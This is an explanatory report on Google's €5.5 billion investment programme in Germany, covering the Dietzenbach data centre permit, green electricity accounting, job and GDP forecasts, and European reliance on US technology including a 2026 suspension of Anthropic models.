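Google gives no separate figure for any of these. Its forecasts of jobs and growth also cover the whole programme, so they don't show how the money is divided. It is also unclear what Google counts as investment. The announcement's opening mentions "infrastructure and offices", while Justus, in the same document, adds carbon-free energy and digital training. A long-term electricity contract is normally a running cost, and for a large data centre it can be a very big one. If Google includes it, less of the €5.5 billion is left for building.

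Baxtel, a trade directory of data centres, lists most of the money as earmarked for Dietzenbach but gives no source. This is plausible because a large data centre costs far more than a few office floors. Even if Google had spent €50 million converting its Berlin office, a lot for three floors, that would be less than 1% of the €5.5 billion.

Some of the plans were also much older than the announcement. According to Baxtel, Google bought the Dietzenbach plot, about 5.8 hectares in a business park, in 2021. The permit applications date from March 2024, twenty months before the announcement. Ministers welcomed the investment as a sign of confidence in Germany, which it may be, but Google had chosen the site under an earlier government.

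Spread evenly over four years, the programme comes to about €1.4 billion a year. Kaufmann cites a Bitkom estimate that all data centre investment in Germany would reach about €12 billion in 2025, so Google's yearly spending would be roughly a ninth of that if all of it went into data centres. That is a large share for one company, but the programme is small next to Google's spending elsewhere. In November 2026 Google announced $17 billion for a single campus in Wyoming and $15 billion for Malaysia over two years, Baxtel reported. The whole German programme was worth about $6.4 billion when Google announced it.

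The programme uses no public money for construction, but Google wants the state to make electricity cheaper, which could leave taxpayers or other electricity customers bearing part of the running costs. In its response to the digital ministry's September 2025 consultation on a data centre strategy, Google (2025) asked for a lower electricity tax on data centres and for the planned industrial electricity price to cover them. It also asked for a replacement for a discount on grid fees that ends on 31 December 2028. Without one, it warned, the fees for data centres would rise steeply in 2029, the last year of the investment programme.

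### Who is building in Dietzenbach?

The most detailed public record of the Dietzenbach site is a permit for its emergency diesel generators, which keep the servers running if the power fails. On 23 June 2026 the regional authority in Darmstadt approved 38 generators for a data centre called DC1A. The 96-page permit, Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Genehmigungsbescheid Rechenzentrum Redtec Computing Dietzenbach* (2026), lists Redtec Computing GmbH as the applicant.

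Redtec is almost certainly a Google company. The permit names Paul Terence Manicle as Redtec's managing director, and a business-data profile, Zonebourse's *Paul Manicle*, lists him as running both Redtec and Google Germany GmbH. Redtec's address, ABC-Straße 19 in Hamburg, is also the one Google gives in *Google Germany GmbH* (2026), its entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Baxtel also treats the DC1A permit as part of Google's project.

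The permit also gives some idea of the data centre's size, which Google's announcement leaves out. The headline figure of 230 megawatts measures the energy in the diesel that all the engines burn at full load, and a large diesel generator turns only about 40% of that into electricity. Thirty-six of the engines supply the server halls in groups of four, and if one fails, the other three can carry the group's load. The halls must therefore be able to run on 27 engines, which would produce between 65 and 70 megawatts.

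This is a rough estimate of the most that DC1A's halls could need. Greenpeace counts Dietzenbach among projects with grid connections above 100 megawatts. Both figures could be right, since Baxtel describes DC1A as the first building on the site, and companies often order a larger connection than they need at first.

### What the generators mean for the neighbours

The nearest homes are about 40 metres from the edge of the site. The permit allows the engines to run in an emergency for up to 481 hours a year, or 20 days. Engineers from the testing company TÜV Rheinland calculated this limit as the longest the engines could run before nitrogen dioxide in the air became a problem. Hardly anyone expects them to run that long. Between 2008 and 2020, power cuts on Hesse's lower-voltage networks came to between 7 and 12 minutes a year, according to the permit.

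Residents are more likely to notice the tests. Each engine will run once a month, on a working day between 7 am and 8 pm, and once a year all of a building's engines will run together for an hour. The engines have catalysts to reduce nitrogen oxides but no soot filters. In a power cut, the noise at the worst-affected flats could reach 66 decibels, well above the normal limit there. German rules allow this in emergencies, and the authority expected no danger to health. It found that the engines would stay at least 6 decibels below the limits in normal operation.

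The public had little part in the procedure. The Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt first described the application in *Vorhaben der Redtec Computing GmbH* (2025), a notice dated 24 November, less than two weeks after Google's announcement. It set a public hearing for 17 March 2026, then cancelled it three weeks beforehand in *Öffentliche Bekanntmachung* (2026) without giving a reason. German authorities can drop such hearings when nobody objects, or when they think the objections need no discussion, so the cancellation may mean that few people objected.

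The permit took 27 months from application to approval. Google had complained to the digital ministry about slow approvals and proposed that officials check drafts before companies formally submit them, which it said could save several months. In this case the delay was not obviously the authority's fault, because Redtec submitted its last documents on 20 June 2026, three days before it got the permit.

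### Will Dietzenbach open in 2027?

At the press conference in November 2025, Marianne Janik, who runs Google Cloud in northern Europe, said the first module in Dietzenbach would go into operation in 2027, heise reported. The town's mayor, Dieter Lang, said that the excavators were already at work and that everything pointed to "we will be finished in 2027". His statement may promise more than hers, because the first module may be only one part of the site.

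The data centre itself needed separate building permission from the district of Offenbach, which it had by the time the authority approved the generators. Redtec had also asked to start work on the generators before their permit was issued. It withdrew that request on 18 June 2026, five days before the permit, so it had presumably not installed any by then. A large data centre can't sensibly sell cloud services without emergency power, so Redtec has at most eighteen months to install and test enough generators for a first module in 2027.

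That should be possible, but there are signs that the whole site will be finished later. In October 2026 Google still listed the Dietzenbach data centre as "in development". Baxtel gives the year as 2028 and classes the site as planned, which is hard to reconcile with the excavators the mayor mentioned, unless they were only preparing the ground. The permit allows much more time. It lapses if Redtec doesn't start building the generator plant within a year of the permit becoming final, or doesn't start operating it within three years, around the middle of 2029. Google also opened its Hanau data centre a year later than Justus had promised. A first module late in 2027 and the rest in 2028 or after would fit this evidence better than a finished site in 2027.

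The mayor of Dietzenbach said Google chose the town because it has the space data centres need. It also has nine 110-kilovolt high-voltage lines, which he said were there exclusively for the operators. Google had told the ministry that new sites in some countries wait seven to ten years for a grid connection. Plots with power lines are very valuable around Frankfurt, where many companies want to build.

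### Hanau and the offices

Google broke ground on the Hanau extension on 28 April 2026, according to Baxtel, which expects building work to continue into 2028. On 5 May, the trade magazine IP-Insider also reported that construction had started. The existing building is the first of three planned phases and serves Google Cloud's Frankfurt region. The extension will therefore mostly give that region more capacity, and customers shouldn't notice any other change.

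After the first of the programme's four years, the finished parts are mainly offices, and the expensive parts are still under construction or not yet running. Google had already taken over the Frankfurt floor when it announced the programme, and it opened the Berlin floors in March 2026. It expected to complete the Munich building, including some areas open to the public, at the end of 2026.

### Ten thousand AI chips?

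Google has not said how many AI chips the German data centres will hold. Kaufmann, writing for the broadcaster DW, cites a Bloomberg figure of "up to 10,000" graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use to train and run AI models. He compares this with the 500,000 planned for one project in Texas.

The 10,000 GPU figure almost certainly belongs to a different project. A week before Google's announcement, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia had presented a €1 billion AI data centre in Munich, which they said would have up to 10,000 GPUs. Kaufmann mentions that project a few lines later without a chip count, so the two probably got mixed up. Google's announcement doesn't give a GPU count. Such a count would also be a poor measure of Google's capacity, because the company designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs much of its AI on them.

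### Two ways to count green electricity

A data centre takes its electricity from the same grid as everyone else. When a company says its data centre runs on green power, it means that it has paid for a certain amount of wind or solar electricity somewhere. The claim depends heavily on how the company matches that amount to the electricity the data centre uses.

Suppose a day has only four hours, and a data centre uses 10 megawatt-hours in each. Its owner has contracts with wind and solar farms that produce 40 megawatt-hours over the day, mostly around noon.

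| Hour | Use | Green supply | Matched in the same hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 am | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 pm | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 8 pm | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 24 |

Over the whole day, supply equals use, so the owner can claim 100% renewable electricity. Hour by hour, however, the data centre's wind and solar farms cover only 24 of the 40 megawatt-hours it uses, or 60%. Other customers can use the surplus around noon, but the data centre still needs another 16 megawatt-hours at midnight and in the evening, which other power stations, often burning gas or coal, have to provide.

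Annual matching works like the first calculation, but over a year instead of a day. Google has matched its electricity use with renewable energy this way since 2017, but only as a worldwide total, so a wind farm in America can offset the electricity used by a data centre in Hesse. The carbon-free energy share is stricter because the electricity has to come from the same grid in the same hour. Google wants to reach 100% by this measure on every grid it uses by 2030.

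The German contracts fit this second aim. Under the extended deal, Engie combines new onshore wind and solar farms, the Ørsted offshore wind farm, and storage in batteries and hydroelectric plants for Google. Offshore wind helps because it often blows at night. Storage helps more directly. In the example, a battery that moved 8 of the 16 spare megawatt-hours from noon to the evening and midnight would raise the hourly match from 60% to 80%, ignoring losses, while the daily figure stayed at 100%.

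Google's score also counts carbon-free electricity that is already in the ordinary grid supply. If half the grid electricity at midnight and in the evening were carbon-free, the score in the example would also be 80%, without a battery. The score can therefore improve because Google bought more suitable electricity, or just because Germany's grid became cleaner.

### From 68% to 85%?

In November 2025, Google projected that its German operations would run "at or near 85%" carbon-free energy in 2026. According to a footnote, the actual figure may differ because of the weather, delays or cancellations at the power plants, or changes in how much electricity Google uses.

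AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of algorithms and AI, put the share at 68% for 2024 and said fossil fuels covered the rest, heise reported. If both figures are right and measure the same thing, Google would have cut the remainder from 32% to 15% in two years.

However, a higher carbon-free share doesn't necessarily mean much less electricity from other sources, because total use can grow too. Two new building projects could well double Google's electricity use in Germany over the next few years. If its carbon-free share rose from 68% to 85% in that time, the amount not covered by carbon-free energy would only fall from 32% to 30% of the original total, since 15% of the doubled use is 30% of the original.

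This is why AlgorithmWatch's complaint about disclosure is more important than the 68% itself. Julian Bothe, who works on climate and AI there, said that Google doesn't disclose the total electricity use of its German data centres and that outsiders can't check its percentages. He added that nobody outside the company knows how much electricity it uses in data centres it rents from others, which presumably include those behind its Berlin-Brandenburg cloud region. He also said Google appeared to be breaking the Energy Efficiency Act, which requires operators to publish the consumption of their own data centres.

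The last accusation is serious, but Bothe put it cautiously, and heise's report contains no ruling by an authority and no response from Google. Bothe was at least as critical of the government, which he said wanted to abolish the act in all but name, a move he called a "fatal signal". Doing so would remove the legal duty that could settle the argument, because anyone testing Google's claims would need to know its total consumption.

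### Cooling with air

Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. Many data centres do this by evaporating water, which is efficient but can use a lot of drinking water in summer. Google plans to cool Dietzenbach with dry air instead. In such a system, fans blow outside air past pipes or coils that carry the heat, as in a car's radiator, and no water evaporates. The fans, and sometimes extra cooling machines, use more electricity on hot days, though. Baxtel lists air cooling for Hanau as well.

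Part of Dietzenbach's business park is in a water protection area, which makes dry cooling a sensible choice there. Redtec needed an exemption from the area's rules to store diesel there, which the authority granted. The six diesel tanks hold 480 cubic metres in total and have double walls and leak detectors.

Janik also told reporters that the technology offered "four times the computing power" and used "84 percent less energy than an average data center". The second figure probably refers only to overhead, the electricity used for cooling and everything else besides the computers, because an 84 percent cut in total energy would be extraordinary. Engineers measure overhead by dividing a data centre's total electricity use by the part that reaches the computers. Baxtel gives this ratio as 1.09 for both of Google's Hessian sites, which means 9 units of overhead for every 100 the computers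 use. Dietzenbach isn't running yet, so the figure must be a target or a company average.

A commonly cited industry average is about 1.56, or 56 units of overhead, and 9 is 84% less than 56. But the total falls only from 156 to 109. That saving of about 30% is still considerable, though much smaller than the one Janik seemed to promise.

### Heat for 2,000 homes

Some of the waste heat from the Dietzenbach data centre is supposed to warm more than 2,000 households. Google has an agreement with Energieversorgung Offenbach (EVO), which runs the local district heating network, a system of insulated pipes that carries hot water from a central source to many buildings. According to Kaufmann's article, the waste heat would also provide hot water. This would be Google's first heat recovery project in Germany, after a pilot in Finland.

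Waste heat from servers is hard to use mainly because it is lukewarm. The air leaving a server is typically at 30 to 40°C, while many district heating networks need water at 70°C or more. Usually, a heat exchanger first transfers heat from the data centre's cooling system to a separate water circuit. A heat pump then raises the temperature, much as a refrigerator moves heat from the food to the air behind it. The hot water flows through the network to the buildings, where heat exchangers in the cellars transfer the heat to the radiators and taps. The cooled water then returns to be reheated.

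The heat pump needs electricity, so the heat isn't free, but it can replace a good deal of gas. Google's announcement doesn't give a price for the heat or say who will pay for the equipment, only that the two companies have "created the necessary conditions" for feeding the heat into the network. The homes can't get any heat until the servers are running, in 2027 at the earliest.

Two thousand homes would also use only a small part of the available heat. If the data centre drew a steady 30 megawatts, less than half of what its generators could supply, it would give off about 260 gigawatt-hours of heat a year. Two thousand households typically need 20 to 30 gigawatt-hours, roughly a tenth of that. The rest would go into the air, partly because people hardly heat their homes in summer and a heating network reaches a limited number of buildings. The project is still useful for the households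 it supplies, and EVO could presumably connect more later.

### Greenpeace's rating

In November 2026 Greenpeace rated 33 data centre projects in Germany that were planned or under construction and had grid connections of more than 100 megawatts. *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check* (Kuhn and Vargas, 2026) ranked Google's Dietzenbach site 24th, with a score of 3.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The median score was 3.6.

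The score combines twelve indicators in four categories. Environmental impact counts for half, with most emphasis on renewable energy and on water use in dry regions. Social impact, governance and political impact count for a sixth each. Dietzenbach got 3.4 for environmental impact, 3.0 for social impact, 4.7 for governance and 5.0 for political impact, which gives a weighted average of 3.8.

Sixteen of the 33 projects scored from 3.5 to 4.0, a range Greenpeace classes as having "serious shortcomings". It wants work on these projects to stop until the companies have thoroughly revised their plans. Greenpeace called only two projects acceptable: one in Lübbenau by Schwarz Digits, which belongs to the same group as the supermarket chain Lidl, and one in Nauen by the operator maincubes. Six scored worse than 4.0, including three of Amazon's.

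Google's overall rank makes the Dietzenbach site look worse for the environment than Greenpeace's environmental figures do. On the environmental score alone, it would share 15th place with two others, about the middle of the field. Its governance and political scores pull it down. All nine projects by Amazon, Microsoft and Google got the worst possible political score, and no other project got worse than 4.0, so this category seems to reflect the owner much more than the building. If Dietzenbach had got 3.5 for political impact, the most common score, its total would have been just under 3.6, which would have moved it up several places but kept it in the same class. The exact rank doesn't mean much, because five projects share the rounded score of 3.8 and Google's is the last of them.

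The governance score is harder to dismiss. At 4.7, it is clearly worse than the average of about 4.0 for the 33 projects, and governance had the worst average of the four categories. Kuhn and Vargas criticise operators for keeping quiet about electricity, cooling and waste heat, and for giving local people too little say. They want companies to publish a data centre's capacity, efficiency, and expected electricity and water use before getting a permit. A year earlier, AlgorithmWatch had made much the same complaint about data centres that Google was already running.

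In its November 2025 statements, Google explained how it would cool the Dietzenbach site, where the waste heat would go and which energy companies would supply its German operations, but not how much electricity the site would use. Publishing that figure would take little effort and would raise the governance score more than any change Google could still make to the building.

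## How many jobs and how much growth could the investment bring?

Google expects the investment to support about 9,000 jobs a year in Germany through 2029 and to add an average of €1.016 billion a year to GDP. That is about 0.02% of Germany's GDP. Most of the jobs would be at building firms, suppliers and local businesses, and many of the people in them would probably have work anyway. The data centres in Dietzenbach and Hanau will need only about 100 people each.

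Press coverage of the Berlin centre also mentioned a much larger figure, €440 billion a year. That is an estimate of what generative AI could be worth to the whole German economy, whichever company supplies it.

### Who made the forecast?

Google gave both figures in one sentence of its announcement and named no study, author or method. Justus prefaced the jobs figure with "we estimate" at the press conference, according to Reuters' *Google 5.5 bln eur investment plan will secure 9,000 jobs in Germany* (2025).

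The most likely author of the German forecast is Implement Consulting Group, a Danish consultancy, though this is a guess. Google commissioned the firm's *A greener and more digital Germany* (2023), a study of the roughly €1 billion Google had invested in German digital infrastructure since 2017. The firm was still doing similar work in July 2026, when it published *Enabling an AI-first and future ready Irish economy* (2026), "developed in partnership with Google". The 2023 study explains how consultants arrive at figures of this kind.

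Implement Consulting Group estimated that Google's spending supported 5,240 jobs in Germany in 2022:

- 2,090 direct jobs, held by people who build or run the facilities, including outside contractors, security guards and cleaners
- 1,360 indirect jobs at suppliers, such as power companies and equipment makers
- 1,790 induced jobs at shops, cafés and other businesses where all these people spend their wages

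Justus spoke more loosely of 9,000 "indirect jobs in the region", according to Khaleej Times' *Google to invest $6.4 billion in cloud infrastructure in Germany* (2025), while Google's announcement refers to the whole country. heise quotes him on "classic multiplier effects" at supplier companies. He presumably meant that few of the 9,000 jobs would be at Google.

### How a model turns spending into jobs

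Implement used an input-output model, which starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. Implement used an OECD table with 45 industries.

Suppose every German firm spends 40 cents of each euro of sales on German suppliers and 20 cents on imports. The other 40 cents goes to wages and profits, which are the firm's contribution to GDP. Suppose also that every €1 million of sales provides work for six people. If Google pays a builder €100 million, the builder pays €40 million to German suppliers, they pay €16 million to theirs, and so on. Total sales come to 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about €167 million.

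Workers and owners then spend part of their income. If 30 cents of each euro they earn goes to German firms, this starts another chain of sales, which raises all the totals by a quarter.

| | Sales (€ million) | GDP (€ million) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder (direct) | 100 | 40 | 600 |
| Suppliers (indirect) | 67 | 27 | 400 |
| Consumer spending (induced) | 42 | 17 | 250 |
| Total (rounded) | 208 | 83 | 1,250 |

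The builder's 600 jobs have become 1,250, a multiplier of about 2.1. The principle is the same with 45 industries, but each has its own proportions. Economists put these in a matrix A and multiply the original spending by (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the matrix version of the number 1.

The result depends heavily on how much of the money is spent in Germany. If Google spent half of the €100 million on servers made in Asia, the German builder would get only €50 million and every number in the table would halve.

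Such a model also assumes an unlimited supply of workers, so a builder that needs 600 people can hire them without leaving any other firm short. Implement acknowledges that its model produces gross figures, which don't subtract whatever Google's projects draw away from the rest of the economy. The model also assumes fixed proportions, so a firm with twice the orders needs exactly twice the staff.

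### What Google's figures amount to

Nine thousand jobs a year for four years equal 36,000 job-years, where a job-year is one person's work for one year. The number of people employed is smaller, because a technician who works on the project from 2026 to 2029 counts four times. The €5.5 billion investment works out to about €153,000 per job-year.

The GDP forecast adds up to about €4.06 billion over four years, or 74 cents for every euro Google spends. If about a third of this is induced, as with the jobs in Implement's study, the builders and their suppliers account for roughly 50 cents. In the example above, they accounted for €67 million out of €100 million, and imports for the rest. By the same reasoning, about half of Google's money would go on imports, or on purchases such as land that add almost nothing to GDP. That is realistic for buildings full of foreign-made chips, and it suggests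 that the forecast did leave out much of the imported equipment.

The forecast is also modest compared with an earlier estimate. Copenhagen Economics, another consultancy, studied €3.2 billion that Google had spent on data centres in Belgium, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands, and €1.1 billion on fibre networks. According to Google's *New data on data centers*, this spending supported €5.4 billion of GDP and an average of 6,600 full-time jobs a year from 2007 to 2017, or €1.26 of GDP per euro and one job-year per €65,000 or so of spending. The older study counted effects across Europe, so its total included suppliers in neighbouring countries. Prices were also lower then, and servers probably took a smaller share of the budget before the AI boom.

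Kristina Sinemus, Hesse's digital minister, called the investment a "GDP booster". Germany's GDP is roughly €4.5 trillion, so the boost is about 0.02%. Even if all the investment went to Hesse, whose economy is about a twelfth the size of Germany's, the boost there would be only around 0.3%. Growth wouldn't be that much higher every year, because steady spending raises GDP once, when it begins, and much of the gain disappears when construction ends.

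### How many of these people would have work anyway?

For 2022, Implement assumed that without Google's earlier investment, 75% of the people in direct and indirect jobs and half of those in induced jobs would have found other work. The headline figure of 5,240 jobs includes these people. Excluding them leaves about 1,760.

For 2017 to 2019, Implement used shares of 95% and 75%, because almost any skilled technician around Frankfurt or Berlin could have found another job. With those shares, only about 620 of the 5,240 jobs would be additional.

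Google's figure of 9,000 jobs is probably also gross, since Implement used the word "support" for its gross count. If the mix of jobs is the same, applying the 2022 shares would give about 3,000 additional jobs, and applying the earlier shares about 1,100. These figures are only illustrations, because Implement warns that its results for the pandemic years do not carry over to other periods, and the true share depends on how easily builders and technicians can find other work between now and 2029.

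The GDP effect shrinks in a similar way. Google's spending contributed €550 million in 2022, but Implement thought two-thirds of this would have happened anyway, which left €200 million. It then added €1 billion for German firms that had become more productive by using Google's cloud, bringing its headline figure to €1.2 billion.

That €1 billion is the weakest part of the study. Implement took an OECD estimate of how much cloud computing raises productivity, applied it to the growth of cloud use in Germany and credited Google with a share of the gain based on its market share. In a separate calculation of the "social return" on Google's investment, Implement assumed that half of this benefit would have occurred without Google, because customers would have gone to other providers. But it kept the full €1 billion in the headline total. Halving it there too would reduce the total to about €700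 million.

Productivity may still be the more important benefit in the long run. If a carmaker can design cars faster by renting more computing power, it gains from the data centre long after construction ends. From Justus's description, the forecast of 9,000 jobs doesn't seem to cover such gains.

### What stays in Dietzenbach and Hanau

Janik told Reuters that the investment would involve 100 people working in Dietzenbach and 100 in Hanau. Google's forecast is 45 times their total. The figures differ because Janik was talking about people at the two data centres, while the forecast includes builders, suppliers and shop assistants all over Germany.

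Some of the other jobs will remain when construction ends. Running Google's German infrastructure contributed €310 million to GDP in 2022 before Implement's deductions, compared with €240 million from investing in it. Google will keep buying electricity, maintenance and spare parts for its data centres, but it will no longer need construction workers, who held about 1,200 of the 5,240 jobs in 2022.

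Google's own workforce in Germany may shrink. In November 2026, Google extended a severance programme in five countries, including Germany, to help offset the rising cost of data centres, according to trend.at's *Google verlängert Abfindungsangebote für Beschäftigte* (2026). The programme began in June, and Google did not say how many people had accepted. If 8% of its roughly 2,500 German employees did, the losses would cancel out the 200 jobs at the data centres. Google's parent company plans to invest up to $205 billion in data centres in 2026 and considerably more in 2027, so the pressure to cut staff costs is unlikely to end soon.

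Implement put the tax revenue from Google's investment and operations at €210 million in 2022. The figure includes taxes that suppliers, shops and all their employees paid anywhere in Germany, so it is not Google's own tax bill. It is also a gross figure, so it includes revenue that would have come in anyway. If that were two-thirds of the total, about €70 million would remain.

Dietzenbach will mainly be interested in the trade tax, which German towns levy on business profits. When a company has sites in several towns, the law normally divides this tax by payroll, so a data centre with expensive machines but only 100 employees brings its town a small share. Dietzenbach might do better because a separate company, Redtec, applied for the data centre's generator permit. The town's tax income would then depend on where else Redtec employs people and how much profit Google books at Redtec.

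A data centre also takes up land that other firms could use. Implement estimated that data centres occupy about 1% of industrial land around Frankfurt but have made up around 10% of recent transactions by volume. It thought Google's own effect on land prices was limited. But if a factory with several hundred employees goes elsewhere because it can't find a plot or a grid connection, the region could lose more jobs than the data centre brings, and an input-output model doesn't capture that loss.

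These estimates come from a study that Google paid for, and Implement used the company's data without independently verifying it. A stronger test would compare how employment and tax revenue changed in towns where a large data centre opened with how they changed over the same period in similar towns without one. Such a comparison is unlikely to be possible for Dietzenbach before 2030.

### The €440 billion estimate

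Berlinboxx included the much larger figure in its report on the centre's opening, writing that generative AI could add up to €440 billion a year to the German economy by 2034. It credited the IW, an economic research institute, but did not mention that Google had commissioned the study. Google discloses this in a letter published in the Lobbyregister, where it cites the figure alongside its views on European AI, privacy and competition rules. IW Consult, a subsidiary of the IW, wrote the study, according to Wirtschaft in Sachsen's *KI könnte deutscher Wirtschaft Milliarden einbringen*.

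Three-quarters of the €440 billion comes from *Der digitale Faktor* ("The Digital Factor"), a study that IW Consult (2023) published more than two years before the centre opened. For this part, the consultancy Public First started from a list by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs of tasks that generative AI could automate, and estimated how much more German workers could produce by using the technology. IW Consult also surveyed 2,068 companies and 1,012 members of the public about digital technology, AI and Google's services.

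Such a calculation converts saved time into extra output. Suppose a clerk works 40 hours a week and AI saves her four of them. If she fills those hours with equally useful work, she produces about 11% more. If half of all clerks do the same, the average gain is between 5% and 6%. If her employer has no useful work for her in those four hours, output doesn't rise, though the firm may cut her hours and its costs.

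For Germany as a whole, the result was €330 billion, more than 9% of gross value added, which IW Consult put at €3.5 trillion for 2022. (Gross value added is GDP before taxes and subsidies on products.) An extension of the study in February 2026 added the other €110 billion. A fact sheet from the government's Hightech Agenda Deutschland describes this part as potential for innovation in infrastructure and research. That potential depends on Germany building its own AI value chain, so Germany would not get all of it by only paying to use Gemini.

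### How likely is it?

Google's *Künstliche Intelligenz* acknowledges that the €330 billion depends on at least half of German companies using generative AI. Zimmermann's *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026), a paper from the state development bank KfW, puts the share of small and medium-sized firms using any kind of AI at 20% in February 2026. This share had grown fivefold in six years. It would pass 50% in 2029 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate, but not until about 2037 if it grew by the same number of percentage points each year. A firm that uses a chatbot only for the occasional letter will also count as a user in many surveys, even though it won't become much more productive.

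IW Consult has itself produced a much more cautious figure. In a 2024 study, also for Google, it found that a five-year delay in the deep use of generative AI would reduce the potential gain in 2034 from €330 billion to €80 billion, which would still be about 2% of gross value added. Google's *Wachstum schaffen mit KI* presents this as a warning about a possible loss of €250 billion. But the lower figure is also a forecast of what Germany would gain if its firms adopted AI slowly, as they often have with digital technology.

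The government's fact sheet gives a range from €53 billion to €440 billion, but the two figures measure different things. The lower figure is the expected size of the German AI market in 2032, roughly what customers will pay for AI products. The upper figure is the extra value that all firms could create by using and developing AI. Both could be correct, since a company might pay €1,000 for software that saves it €10,000.

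The estimate could also be too low, because its list of tasks dates from 2023 and AI can now do many more of them, often with less supervision. Firms that use AI well could therefore gain more than Public First assumed, though slow adoption is a bigger obstacle than the limits of the technology.

eco, the association of the German internet industry, argues that a lack of data centres is an obstacle too. It cites another IW Consult estimate, according to which Germany could gain about €410 billion if it raised investment in data centres and other digital hardware to the American level. The association has an interest in this argument, though it is partly right, because AI needs computers somewhere. But German firms can already use Gemini and its competitors over the internet. More capacity in Hesse will help mainly if the existing data centres are full, or if customers need their data or applications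 close by.

None of these figures is a jobs forecast. Output can rise while some people lose their jobs, and Google says in the same letter that it has added $30 million to a fund for training workers hit especially hard by structural change.

The Berlin centre's contribution is a tiny part of either forecast. At the programme's average rate, even a €50 million conversion would have supported only about 330 job-years, mostly for builders who have already finished. The €440 billion would be almost the same without the centre, because it covers AI from every supplier across Germany. The centre might help a start-up find its first investor at an event there, or give a researcher a reason to stay in Berlin, but neither forecast includes those effects.

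## Why do critics fear reliance on US technology, and does the centre add to it?

Critics fear that much of the value from AI will end up in the United States. They also fear that American suppliers could raise prices, pass on European data or stop a service because Washington tells them to. The last of these happened in June 2026, when a US government order to the AI company Anthropic left Europe without two of the most capable AI models for almost three weeks.

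The Berlin centre adds only slightly to dependence on US technology, mainly by teaching start-ups to build on Google's products. The data centres in Hesse add more, although most of their customers would probably rent from another American company otherwise.

### What Europe gets from American firms

Europe relies on American firms for chips, cloud services, AI models and the software that runs on them. Many of its AI specialists also work for American employers.

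The best figures on this reliance are for cloud computing. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70% of the European market, while European providers had 15%, down from 29% in 2017. European providers more than tripled their cloud revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The two largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% of the market each. The European Commission (2026) gave much the same figures when it proposed a law on cloud computing and AI in June 2026.

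John Dinsdale, an analyst at Synergy Research Group, said American cloud providers were investing some €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which he called "an impossible hill to climb" for challengers. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was 43% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026). If Europe's market grew at that rate, a provider with 2% of it would have to increase its revenue by 43% in a year to keep that share.

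The Commission worries mainly about foreign access to cloud data and interruptions to cloud services. American providers must obey American laws, some of which can require them to hand over data even if it is stored in Europe. A decision in Washington could also disrupt services that European hospitals and banks rely on.

With chips, the fear is more about prices and shortages. In July 2026 Bundesbank board member Köhler-Geib, Hesse's digital minister Sinemus and Plattner, the head of the federal IT security agency, published a joint paper on digital sovereignty, *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa*. They wrote that Europe imported 80% of its IT infrastructure and technology from non-European suppliers in 2025, and that these suppliers could largely set their own prices. The figure covers much more than chips, and not all of those suppliers are American.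 They also doubted that any country could build a fully independent chip supply chain. Even the United States depends on the Netherlands for the machines that print the most advanced circuits, which gives Europe something to bargain with.

American companies make the most powerful AI models, which indicates reliance on them better than a market share would. Critics mainly fear losing access. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that even the Commission's July 2026 plan for dealing with AI-assisted cyberattacks relied on negotiated access to American models.

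With software, critics worry about who earns the money. A German company that sells a Gemini-based assistant passes part of what its customers pay to Google. About €110 billion a year of the €440 billion estimate depends on a German AI value chain, which gives a rough idea of what is at stake.

Critics worry that people trained at German universities will use their skills for a foreign employer. Some of these graduates, like Uszkoreit, later start companies with headquarters in California. Nobody seems to have a good count of how many of Germany's AI specialists work for American firms.

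### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released a model called Fable 5 to the public days earlier. A small group of organisations used Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to find security holes in software. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

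Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the Trump administration feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. It said this technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process, and called the order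 a misunderstanding.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said US export controls on Anthropic "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

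Americans regained access first. In late June the government let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, Bove reported. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, with extra safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release.

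It is less clear what happened to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA lost access while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version. But Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* quotes an ENISA official as saying, shortly before the order, that the agency had no active access yet. ENISA may therefore have lost access it had been promised, not access it was already using.

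The practical damage was probably limited, since most European customers could use a slightly weaker model for the nineteen days, as American customers without special access also had to. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, an analysis from an American think tank, nevertheless concludes that operators of essential services need alternatives, because Washington has shown it can cut off access immediately and on its own.

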